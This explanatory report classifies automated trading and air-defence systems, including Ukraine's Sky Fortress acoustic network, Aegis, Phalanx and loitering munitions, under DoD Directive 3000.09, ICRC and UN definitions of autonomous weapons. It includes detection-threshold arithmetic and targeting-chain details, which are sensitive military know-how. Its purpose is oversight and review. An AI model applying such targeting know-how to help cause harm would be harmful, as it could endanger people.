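Some market making is only partly automated, particularly in bonds. Many bonds trade rarely, and clients often ask a few dealers for a price rather than looking on an exchange. A dealer's software may calculate the price and leave a person to send it, or may answer small requests automatically and pass large ones to a trader. In *Reply form for the Consultation Paper*, its response to an ESMA consultation in 2021, the International Capital Market Association (ICMA) objected that bond-market technology often doesn't fit the definition of an execution algorithm. ICMA described the technology as mostly automation, which neither triggers executions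 nor generates new orders, and said the technology is less likely to disrupt the whole market than share-trading algorithms are.

That objection is somewhat persuasive for software that only moves a dealer's own price from one screen to another. It is less so for software that calculates the price, because price is among the parameters the directive names. A bond dealer that answers requests for up to €1 million automatically, and sends larger ones to a trader with a suggested price, would need two entries in its record. The small trades are autonomous and algorithmic, while the large ones involve a decision aid. The legal classification of the large trades depends on the same dispute about approval that applies to the screen with a proposed order.

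## How a military sensor network turns signals into targets

Air-defence software, like the bond dealer's, may act alone in some cases and wait for a person in others. A weapons reviewer can find out which it does by tracing one detection from the sensor to the shot, much as a compliance officer traces an order. The chain has seven steps: detection, association of detections into a track, classification, identification as friend or foe, threat ranking, pairing with a weapon, and engagement. The US Navy's specification for ships' manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides the work in nearly the same way, into detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon pairing, engagement, and an assessment of the result.

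Ukraine's Sky Fortress network is useful to trace because its sensors are simple. They are microphones on radio towers and telephone poles that pick up drones and cruise missiles flying too low for radar. *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026), an article on the defence site Warsight, says the network has a control platform called SkyMap and reportedly 14,000 to 15,000 sensors. In mid-2025 an engineer on the project told UNITED24 Media, for its article *Sky Fortress*, that NATO had committed money for another 15,000, some of which would replace the oldest units. Lithuania began deploying a pilot version that can also use radio signals in October 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026).

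### Detection against a threshold

A small computer at each sensor scores how closely a short stretch of sound resembles the sound of an engine of interest. If the score is above a threshold, the sensor reports a detection. Otherwise it sends nothing, and nobody sees the score.

The threshold has large effects because the computers run the test so often. If 1,000 sensors each make one test a second, the network makes 3.6 million tests an hour. If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a drone when there is none, the network produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds, and an operator who received them all would soon stop checking them.

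The usual remedy is to require detections from several sensors. On a triangular grid, 1,000 sensors form almost 2,000 triangles of neighbours. If errors are independent, the chance that all three sensors in a given triangle raise a false alarm in the same second is one in a trillion. The whole network would produce about one false report every sixteen years.

Requiring all three sensors to detect a drone also makes the network miss real ones. If each sensor detects a drone in earshot 90% of the time, all three detect it only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so the network misses 27% of real drones on each test. Accepting any two of the three would cut that to about 3%, but would produce a false report roughly every nine hours. Repeating the test also helps, since a drone stays in earshot for many seconds. If misses are independent, the chance of missing a drone three times in a row under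 the stricter requirement is 2%.

Real errors are not independent, though. When one sensor makes a mistake, its neighbours are more likely to make one too. A gust of wind can blow across all three masts, and all three microphones can pick up the same motorbike. The sensors also run the same software, so if one misidentifies a sound, the others probably will too. Suppose that 1% of the 360 hourly false alarms come from noises that set off a whole triangle. Those 3.6 alarms, in groups of three, would produce 1.2 false reports an hour instead of one in sixteen years. Misses also cluster, because a wind that drowns out an engine may blow for an hour.

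A reviewer should therefore ask where a supplier's error rates come from. Davis (2024), in *Mobility Matters*, an article in a US Army air-defence journal, credits the Sky Fortress classifier with a "zero percent false positive rate" but doesn't describe the test. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on 10,000 recordings of harmless noise, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 1,080 false alarms an hour in the imaginary network.

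The best-known detection figure, 99.6% of cruise missiles and Shahed attack drones, comes from the developers. They gave it to SHIELD for *Acoustic Lily Pads* (2024), a study that proposes defending Guam with similar sensors. Such a figure can only include drones that somebody noticed in some other way, for example when they exploded. The foreword to *The War against Trucks*, a history of an earlier American sensor network, warns that what "succeeded brilliantly in tests may fail in actual combat".

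### What the threshold should be

Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with picking out signals from noise, gives a rule for setting the threshold. The software should report a drone when

P(sound | drone) / P(sound | no drone) > [P(no drone) × cost of a false alarm] / [P(drone) × cost of a miss]

The left side is how many times likelier the sound is if a drone is present than if none is. The right side contains nothing about the sound. It depends on how common drones are, known as the base rate, and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. (This version counts correct answers as costing nothing.)

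Suppose commanders consider a missed drone 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. During a heavy attack, a drone might be in earshot in one test out of 1,000. The odds against a drone are then 999 to 1, and dividing 999 by 1,000 gives a threshold of about 1, so a sensor should report any sound that is at least as likely with a drone present as without one. On a quiet border, a drone might be in earshot in one test out of a million. The threshold rises to about 1,000, so the sensor should report only sounds that are at least 1,000 times as likely with a drone present as without one.

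The same threshold gives very different results in the two places. With the 90% detection rate and the 1 in 10,000 false-alarm rate, nine out of ten alarms are real during the attack, compared with fewer than one in a hundred on the quiet border. The sensors perform equally well in both places, but an officer who learned to trust their alarms during the attack would be badly misled on the quiet border.

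Ukraine and Lithuania differ in this way. Russia launched about 273 drones a day at Ukraine in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Lithuania has had a number of incidents with suspicious drones, but not hundreds a day. Base rates also change over time within a country. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* reports that Ukraine destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October 2026, while in September and October 2022 it shot down about 220 Shaheds. A threshold that suited 2022 would be far too strict now.

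The harm done by false alarms and misses is harder to establish than base rates. A false alarm may waste a crew's evening or send a whole region's residents to shelters, and a miss may leave a hole in a field or set a power station on fire. Engineers rarely have the authority to compare these harms, but somebody has to enter a threshold before the network can run. Even if they choose one only to keep the number of alarms bearable, they have set a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, and that ratio can be calculated. For instance, using the quiet border's threshold of 1,000 during the heavy attack treats a wasted trip as being as bad as a missed drone, which few commanders would agree to.

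Many radar designers fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and then detect as many targets as they can within it, without specifying how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. This is sensible when nobody can agree on how bad a miss is, but the chosen rate is still a judgement about how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more aircraft. A reviewer should find out who approved the rate and whether that person knew how many targets the radar would miss as a result.

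### From detections to a track

The next step combines separate detections of the same object into a track. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second. If it reaches one microphone two seconds before another, its source is 680 metres closer to the first. The possible positions lie along a curve. The delay at a third microphone gives a second curve, and the source is normally where the two cross. Three sensors therefore help to locate a drone as well as to reject false alarms. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská obrana drony také poslouchá*, a Czech article, describes how Zvook, a smaller Ukrainian acoustic network, uses this method to calculate a target's direction, height and speed from small differences in arrival time.

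A drone's position is already out of date when the computer calculates it, because sound takes time to reach the sensors. Zvook's sensors can detect a drone from up to 5 kilometres away, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*, and sound takes about 15 seconds to cover that distance. In that time, a drone flying at 180 km/h moves more than 700 metres, and one flying at 500 km/h moves about two kilometres. The delay matters more than it used to because nearly 60% of the drones in the November figures were fast, jet-powered Shaheds. Transmission adds further delay. Zvook's data takes less than 12 seconds to reach Ukraine's Delta command system, according to Militarnyi, while SHIELD says a Sky Fortress sensor sends its signal within 30 seconds of detection.

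Software corrects for the delay by predicting where the object has gone and looking for the next detection near that spot. Someone has to set the size of the search area. If it is too small, the software records a sharply turning drone as two tracks, and if it is too large, the software records two drones flying close together as one. Programmers may also set a minimum speed for tracks, which removes most tractors but also any aircraft flying slower than that.

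In Sky Fortress, a central server combines the alerts, confirms the target's type and speed, and calculates its path. A neural network, a program that has learned its rules from examples, then filters out what it classes as false positives. Operators and gun crews see a moving symbol on a map, but not the detections that the network removed. "Twelve drones approaching" is therefore the software's estimate, although it looks like a count.

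### Classification and identification

Classification estimates what type of object a track represents. A typical program gives each possible type a probability, such as 70% for a Shahed, 20% for a motorbike and 10% for a light aircraft. If the screen shows only the most likely type, the officer sees a Shahed symbol but not the 30% probability that the object is something else. A program with no category for crop-spraying aircraft must assign them to another type, unless its designers included an "unknown" category.

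The developers told SHIELD that Russia also altered the Shahed's noise and flying height, and that detection fell to 95.5% until they updated the software. Davis puts the loss of accuracy from the changed noise at 3%, and says that developers retrained the classifier after a few detections of the new sound. These figures suggest that the classifier works well despite modest changes, but again the sources give few details of how they were measured.

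An American sensor network from the Vietnam War shows how a classification can take the place of a targeting decision. From late 1967, Igloo White monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos, with air-dropped sensors, which eventually numbered 20,000 according to Correll's *Igloo White*. They picked up sounds and ground vibrations, and aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins*, computers there sifted the data for analysts, who assigned air strikes, and the centre also predicted when and where convoys would travel. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, the centre passed target information to combat commanders, who sent the aircraft. In both accounts, people made the decision to strike. But a vibration can show that a heavy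 vehicle passed without showing what it carried, so a strike on a predicted convoy depended on an earlier assumption that trucks on the trail were carrying enemy supplies.

Identification as friend or foe is a separate step, because an officer may know that something is a drone without knowing whose it is. Military aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer a coded signal with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken or switched off, and civilian aircraft don't carry the military codes. Software therefore usually combines the reply with other clues, such as whether the aircraft has a flight plan on file, where it came from and whether it is following an airline route.

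Designers have to decide how the software should label a track when these clues conflict or are missing. The same evidence can be labeled "unknown", which leaves open whether the track is hostile, or "assumed hostile", which nearly settles it. Mistaken identity contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and to Patriot missile batteries shooting down two allied aircraft in 2003.

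Sound is particularly weak evidence of who owns a drone. Warsight notes that Ukrainian drones have allegedly strayed into Lithuanian airspace after Russian jamming diverted them. A microphone might reveal the engine type, but a Lithuanian officer would need another source to learn who launched the drone and why it was there.

### Ranking threats and choosing a weapon

When there are more hostile tracks than weapons, software can rank them. Suppose a drone is 6 kilometres from an electrical substation and flying at 50 metres a second, so it will arrive in two minutes. A cruise missile is 40 kilometres from a power station and flying at 250 metres a second, so it will arrive in 2 minutes 40 seconds. Ranking by arrival time puts the drone first, while ranking by likely damage puts the missile first because its warhead is several times heavier. Both rankings are arithmetically correct, so whoever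 chose the formula determined which threat the officer sees at the top of the list.

A formula for pairing threats with weapons also includes the chance of stopping the threat and the cost of trying. UNITED24 Media compares a $5 million Patriot interceptor with a $100,000 Shahed drone. Suppose the Shahed would do $2 million of damage, the interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping it, and a truck-mounted machine gun has a 50% chance. The interceptor prevents $1.8 million of damage on average but costs $5 million. The gun prevents $1 million on average and costs very little, so the formula selects the gun. If the formula counts only property damage, it will still select the gun when the drone is heading for a hospital, unless somebody has put a value on lives or written an exception.

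There is also a military reason to save the interceptor. In a 2026 report for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, Terzi and Khomovska draw on interviews with air-defence personnel. They describe matching the weapon to the threat as a way to avoid using scarce missiles on cheap drones and decoys, and argue that commanders should worry less about individual kills than about how many targets the defence can handle in a short time. A ranking program built on that advice would let some drones through to keep missiles for the next wave. That may well be right, but a commander rather than a programmer should decide which places to leave less protected.

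People still overrule the obvious pairing of weapon and target for reasons that a formula might leave out. Ukrainian air-defence crews are sometimes refused permission to fire at Shaheds because friendly aircraft are overhead hunting cruise missiles, according to an interview in Euromaidan Press' *There are no good hands anymore*. Cruise missiles do more damage than drones, and the interviewee considered the likelihood of hitting a Ukrainian plane "quite high". Whoever refuses permission has decided that missing a drone is better than risking an aircraft. Software could follow the same policy, but only if it had reliable positions for the friendly aircraft and somebody had specified how much weight to give their safety.

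Computers have helped pair weapons with targets since the 1950s. SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was the US Air Force's network for defending North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to large computers, which tracked aircraft and calculated courses for fighters to intercept them. Officers selected tracks on a screen with a light gun, a handheld pointing device, and assigned the weapons. Once an officer had decided on an interception, the computer worked out how to carry it out, much as an execution algorithm works out how to carry out a trader's sale.

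### Engagement

During an engagement, software predicts where the target will be when the bullet or missile arrives and calculates where to aim. In Ukraine, operators at an air-defence centre direct mobile fire groups, small crews with machine guns or shoulder-fired missiles on pickup trucks, to a place along a drone's expected path. The crews can use a program called SkyLock, which receives the drone's course from the server and shows the gunner where to aim, on a tablet or in goggles. The crew then fires.

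SHIELD reports that the developers kept the sensing network separate from command, so local commanders direct their own crews and people still order any attack. Leaving the choice to a person also helps catch false detections. A gunner looking through a thermal sight uses different evidence from the microphones, so a motorbike that caused false detections at three microphones won't fool her. Her check is nearly independent of the microphones, which a check by neighbouring sensors could not be. She loses much of that advantage if darkness or haste leaves her firing at the aiming mark on the screen.

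Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, can engage a target without the crew approving that particular shot, although they can still intervene to stop it. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as designed to cover everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that tracks more than 100 targets automatically. Officers can enter if-then rules, called doctrine statements, that set how the system reacts to certain tracks. A simplified rule might be to engage any track that has no friendly identification, is within 30 kilometres, is heading for the ship and is flying faster than 900 km/h. Some statements only raise an alert or change a track's label, while others can trigger an engagement without further approval.

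The officers who wrote the rule and switched it on, and who can switch it off, made a decision about a class of tracks rather than the individual shot. That decision was more deliberate than one an officer can make in the few seconds before a missile arrives, but the class may include things they never imagined. A damaged friendly jet with a dead transponder, flying fast towards the ship for help, meets all four conditions. An officer looking at that track might wonder why it was alone or hear the pilot on the radio, but the rule doesn't take account of either. By the definitions used here, Aegis is an autonomous decision system while such a rule is active and a decision aid when it waits for approval. US policy has its own categories for weapons, based on who selects the target.

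### Where the software changes class

The same tracking software can belong to any of the three classes, depending on what it adds to a track and what happens next. The table shows the same incoming drone under five possible settings.

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Calculates position and speed from arrival times by a fixed formula | Rule-based analytics |
| Labels the track "Shahed, 70%" or puts it at the top of a threat list | Decision aid |
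| Proposes a gun or missile and waits for an officer to approve | Decision aid |
| Announces an engagement and fires after ten seconds unless someone cancels | Autonomous decision system |
| Fires as soon as the track meets a preset rule | Autonomous decision system |

A sensor network first changes class early in the chain, when its software starts predicting what an object is or which one matters most. Lithuania's defence minister places SkyFortress in surveillance, the first stage of air defence, according to Lrytas' *Lietuvoje diegiama ukrainietiška akustinė dronų aptikimo sistema „SkyFortress“* (2026). That placement is fair, but SkyFortress is a decision aid because its software also classifies targets to help people decide what to shoot at.

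When a software filter discards a faint detection, it makes a choice that no person reviews, and nobody can order an attack on a drone that never appears on the map. The filter could therefore be called an autonomous decision system with a very narrow task, like the venue router. Even so, it makes more sense to classify the network by how it reaches the decision to engage, and to give the filter its own line in the record, with its threshold and the name of whoever approved it. Every radar discards weak echoes, so classifying whole networks by their filters would put an early-warning radar in the same category as a gun that fires by itself.

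The system changes class a second time when its software no longer needs a person's approval to fire, and this may require very little new software. In 2024 the Sky Fortress developers told SHIELD that they planned to connect robotic gun turrets to the network that could track and engage targets by themselves. Such turrets don't seem to have become standard. In late 2026 Yuriy Butusov, a Ukrainian drone-company commander, was still arguing that machine-gun turrets should have AI control and automatic tracking, according to UA.News' *Butusow stwierdził, że rozwój obrony przeciwlotniczej na Ukrainie pozostaje w tyle*. A turret that follows a drone automatically but leaves the trigger to a soldier would still be a decision aid. It would become an autonomous decision system if it could fire on a track from the server without waiting for the soldier, even with the same microphones, classifier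 and map.

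## Classifying a weapon system

Under US policy, a turret that fires on a server's track without waiting for a soldier would be an autonomous weapon system, while one that leaves the trigger to a soldier would be semi-autonomous. These categories come from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs how the US armed forces develop, test and use such weapons. It doesn't bind anyone else, but its definitions have entered the wider public debate, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

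A reviewer can apply the directive by determining, in order, whether something is a weapon system, who selects its targets, whether it can engage them without further intervention, and whether an operator can override it.

### Applying the directive in order

The directive covers weapons that apply any kind of force, lethal or not. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser. It also excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so it wouldn't cover Sky Fortress, whose microphones and map can't apply force.

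If the directive applies, the reviewer must next determine who selects the target. Target selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Software may do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the ones she has selected, choosing when to fire and steering the missile on its final approach.

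The directive's test for autonomy is much narrower than the EU's test for algorithmic trading, because only the choice of target counts. A weapon whose software chooses when to fire can still be semi-autonomous. On ESMA's reading, trading is algorithmic if software sets even one parameter of an order, including its timing, and it remains so even if a trader authorises the order. Under the directive, software can propose a target and the operator still counts as selecting it, provided that she keeps control of that decision.

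An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The word "further" matters because people always intervene at the start, when they load the weapon and switch it on. The reviewer has to check whether anybody must act between activation and the shot. A missile battery that fires only after an officer approves each target isn't autonomous, even if its computer proposed every target.

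The last step is to check for an override. The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button therefore counts only if somebody can use it in time. Suppose a gun detects a missile three kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. If the gun opens fire after four seconds, the operator has only that long to prevent the first shot, and the missile would arrive six seconds later. An operator who is watching the right screen and knows which friendly aircraft are nearby might react in time, but one who has to walk to another compartment to reach the button would not.

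Under the directive, a supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon, though summaries often present semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons as three separate classes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones. An override may exempt a supervised weapon from a senior review, but it doesn't make the weapon semi-autonomous, just as a market-making program remains autonomous when a trader can switch it off.

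### The directive doesn't require a human in the loop

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them or require a human in the loop to approve each engagement. Many people believe otherwise, which the Service attributes partly to news reports.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise that judgment well before a shot is fired, so a system can meet the requirement without a human in the loop. For example, a captain might study the air traffic, decide that no airliners will come near, and switch a gun to automatic for ten minutes. She has judged how, when, where and why to use the gun, though she won't approve any of its shots.

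"Appropriate" is also deliberately flexible. The US government explained in a 2018 paper, quoted in the primer, that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who ran the relevant policy office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

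The Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that supplies it, fell out in 2026 partly over whether humans should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic insisted that they should, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by NDTV. The company would have had less reason to insist if the directive already guaranteed this.

### Which weapons need senior review

The directive requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers at both stages. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Among other things, the officials verify that the design limits engagements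 to the time and area the commander intended, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

A flowchart in the directive helps reviewers work out whether a weapon needs this review. The rules it illustrates amount to the following steps:

1. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review if it has no mode intended for autonomous use.
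2. An operator-supervised weapon needs none if it engages only materiel, meaning equipment, in local defence of a staffed base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft. The attack must also be time-critical, or so large that it could overwhelm the defenders.
3. An operator-supervised weapon needs none if it engages only materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operations.
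4. An autonomous weapon needs none if it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as a microwave device that stalls an engine might.
5. Any other autonomous weapon needs both reviews, unless an earlier approval already covers it.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer applies. A gun approved for use at sea might therefore need another review before the Army could use it in a city, even with identical software.

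Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing, legal review, and controls that make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The Pentagon's acquisition chief must also have weapons programmes document why an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. That document is a good starting point for an outside reviewer who can obtain it.

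The public usually can't find out whether a particular weapon has gone through the Pentagon's senior review for autonomous weapons. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress learns more, because US law now requires the Pentagon to notify it of waivers and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

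### Five common cases

The table applies the directive to five kinds of weapon or tool, with separate rows for two versions of the loitering munition.

| Weapon or tool | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Naval mine | Excluded | No |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a crewed ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it engages only materiel |
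| Loitering munition that attacks only what an operator selects | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no mode intended for autonomous use |
| Loitering munition that searches for and attacks targets alone | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software that only nominates targets | Excluded, or part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |

A homing missile may fly the last part of its route without contact with the person who fired it, but she has already selected the target. Some missiles only start searching for the target after launch, so their classification depends on how she uses them. Suppose a pilot fires at a frigate 80 kilometres away and the missile flies at 250 metres a second. During the flight of 5 minutes 20 seconds, a frigate moving at 15 metres a second can travel 4.8 kilometres. The missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose, has to search at least that far in every direction from the frigate's last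 known position. If a tanker is also in that area, the missile may hit it instead.

Under the directive, this missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected target. For example, the pilot might check the area for other ships, fire from closer in or delay switching on the seeker. If she fired the missile towards an empty-looking stretch of sea, to attack whatever ship it found, she would not have selected a target. The missile would be working as an autonomous weapon, even though its hardware had not changed.

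A modern naval mine can lie on the seabed for months and explode when its sensors detect the magnetic field and sound of a large ship. Nobody intervenes after the crew lays and arms it, so it would probably count as an autonomous weapon if the directive didn't exclude mines. By the definitions used here, it is an autonomous decision system with a very narrow task. The directive doesn't define "mine", and some naval mines release a homing torpedo instead of exploding where they lie. A supplier could argue that such a device is excluded, even though a drone boat that waited on the surface and fired the same torpedo would be an autonomous weapon.

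Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, which many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for fast incoming objects, identifies those that threaten the ship and fires without approval, though the crew can stop it. That makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It also closely fits the exemption for crewed ships, so it needs no senior review when it shoots at missiles. The Aegis rules that allow a ship to engage certain tracks without approval can be exempt for the same reason.

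The exemption is harder to apply when the attacker is a crewed jet or speedboat, because the directive doesn't explain how to treat equipment with people inside. Its definition of "materiel" comes from the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms, which wasn't written for this purpose. A reviewer who is unsure can have the request sent to the Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, whose tasks include advising on whether a weapon needs senior review.

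A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving at a target. Examples in Just Security show that the name alone is not enough to classify a weapon. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detected enemy radars and attacked them by itself, so it was arguably autonomous. Operators mostly piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive at a target they had selected. Those versions were semi-autonomous, although they could keep pursuing the target after losing their data connection.

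Some cases are disputed because nobody outside the operation knows how people used the weapon. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone was acting autonomously. Its maker disputes this and states that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. The missing connection doesn't prove autonomy, because a homing missile doesn't need one either. The analysts would need to know whether an operator had selected those targets before the connection ended.

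Software that only nominates targets can't be an autonomous weapon under the directive, because it can't engage anything. Suppose a program searches hours of drone video and gives an analyst a list of twenty vehicles that are probably rocket launchers. As standalone software in a headquarters, the program isn't a weapon system, so the directive doesn't apply. But if a manufacturer builds it into a missile battery that fires only when an officer selects a target, it becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's testing requirements apply.

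The difference is somewhat arbitrary, since the headquarters program may influence far more attacks. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment, people and services it needs to operate, which leaves some room to include the program. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

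### Specific target groups

Most of these answers depend on an operator having selected the target, but the directive also lets the operator select a "specific target group". It defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, rather than a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank. A drone can be semi-autonomous if it is sent to attack "those ten tanks on the bridge road", but not if it is sent to attack "any T-72 in the valley".

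Just Security describes a case in which the two instructions are hard to tell apart. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

The original selection quickly loses its meaning as the tanks move. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the ten tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the circle contains only two other tanks, and the swarm is equally likely to find any of the twelve, the first tank it finds has an 83% chance of belonging to the formation. If there are thirty others, the chance is only 25%, even if the drones' software recognises tanks equally well in both cases.

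The brigade commander could argue that the ten tanks he selected are still the same ten tanks after they scatter. The word "discrete" supports his argument if it refers to membership of the group, since a flotilla remains the same flotilla when its ships spread out. But the argument works only if the drones can tell those ten tanks from others. If they can only recognise that a tank is a T-72, they are in practice attacking a type of target within an area, which doesn't count as a specific target group under the directive.

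The directive's treatment of homing missiles supports a counterargument. A missile's seeker often can't tell the selected frigate from a similar ship, but the missile still counts as semi-autonomous if tactics make a mistake unlikely. By analogy, a swarm that arrives within two minutes and searches a small, well-watched area could also be semi-autonomous. That seems reasonable, but the directive doesn't specify how high the probability of hitting the selected target must be or how long a selection lasts. A limit of 83% would be generous to the brigade, since it would allow about one wrong tank in six.

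The brigade could avoid much of the problem by keeping a surveillance drone over the formation and sending the swarm a separate track for each tank. The commander would then have selected each target, although the software might still confuse two tanks whose paths crossed. Under a separate rule in the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. So whatever class the swarm belongs to, if drones sent to hit a formation on a road lose the tracks, they shouldn't search 314 square kilometres without further operator input unless the commander intended a search that wide.

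### Weapons that could act alone but aren't allowed to

Some weapons can select and attack targets alone, but armed forces use them only with an operator's approval. Just Security discusses the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and carry out a whole mission. Anduril marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview its chief executive described stricter control, with the operator deciding whether to engage each potential target. By that description, the Altius is semi-autonomous in practice, although it could operate autonomously.

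The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets without further intervention. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use, as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can act alone, but that nobody intends to use that way, therefore fits both definitions.

Under the rules on senior review, classification depends on how a weapon is intended to function. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no modes in which "they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The Altius would be exempt if its only intended mode required operators to approve targets, but it would need senior review if it had an autonomous mode for wartime use, even if operators approved every target in peacetime.

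There is a practical case for this rule. Many guided weapons contain cameras and software that an engineer could adapt to choose targets, so a test based on capability alone would include many weapons that nobody plans to use autonomously. Reviewers also can't test a mode that doesn't exist yet. But an army with thousands of drones that have an unused autonomous mode could change its plans and start using that mode overnight. It would be most tempted to do so when enemy jamming cut operators off from their drones. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U drone can reportedly select and attack targets where radio control is impossible.

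The directive partly guards against this. Combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in each region, need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. The restriction is therefore more than a habit, though it still relies on officers following orders.

A weapons reviewer should record what prevents the weapon from acting alone. Its software may have no autonomous mode, or it may have one that operators are only ordered not to use. The reviewer should also find out what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. A drone can remain semi-autonomous if it flies home or continues towards a target already selected, but if it starts choosing its own targets after 30 seconds without contact, it has an autonomous mode, even if the manufacturer calls it something else.

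### The ICRC's and the UN expert group's definitions

Since 2021, the ICRC has defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone switches it on, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

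This definition covers weapons that the US directive leaves out. It has no exclusion for mines, so a naval mine that explodes when it senses a ship would qualify. It also has no category for specific target groups. A drone that a commander sends against one formation, and that then picks which tank to hit and when, would probably count as autonomous because the commander didn't choose the tank. A broad definition needn't lead to an equally broad ban. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to attacking objects that are military by nature.

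A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has worked on another definition, which it calls a characterisation. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes such a system as one or more weapons and other technical parts that function together. The system must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening while it carries out those tasks.

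The draft explicitly covers a radar on one truck and a launcher on another if they work together as one system. It also adds "identify" to the two functions in the US and ICRC definitions. That word might exclude a simple mine that explodes on contact, since the mine doesn't identify anything, but a mine that recognises a type of ship by its sound is harder to exclude.

Under the draft, a system can also qualify even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. For example, if an officer programs a ship to engage anything fast, unidentified and heading towards it, the ship's weapons would still meet the characterisation. The directive classifies them the same way, because a general class of targets isn't a specific target group. The two could differ over a drone sent against one formation of tanks. The directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous, but it could meet the draft's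 characterisation if it identifies and selects each tank itself, because choosing the formation may only set a parameter.

| Case | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile homing on one ship that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
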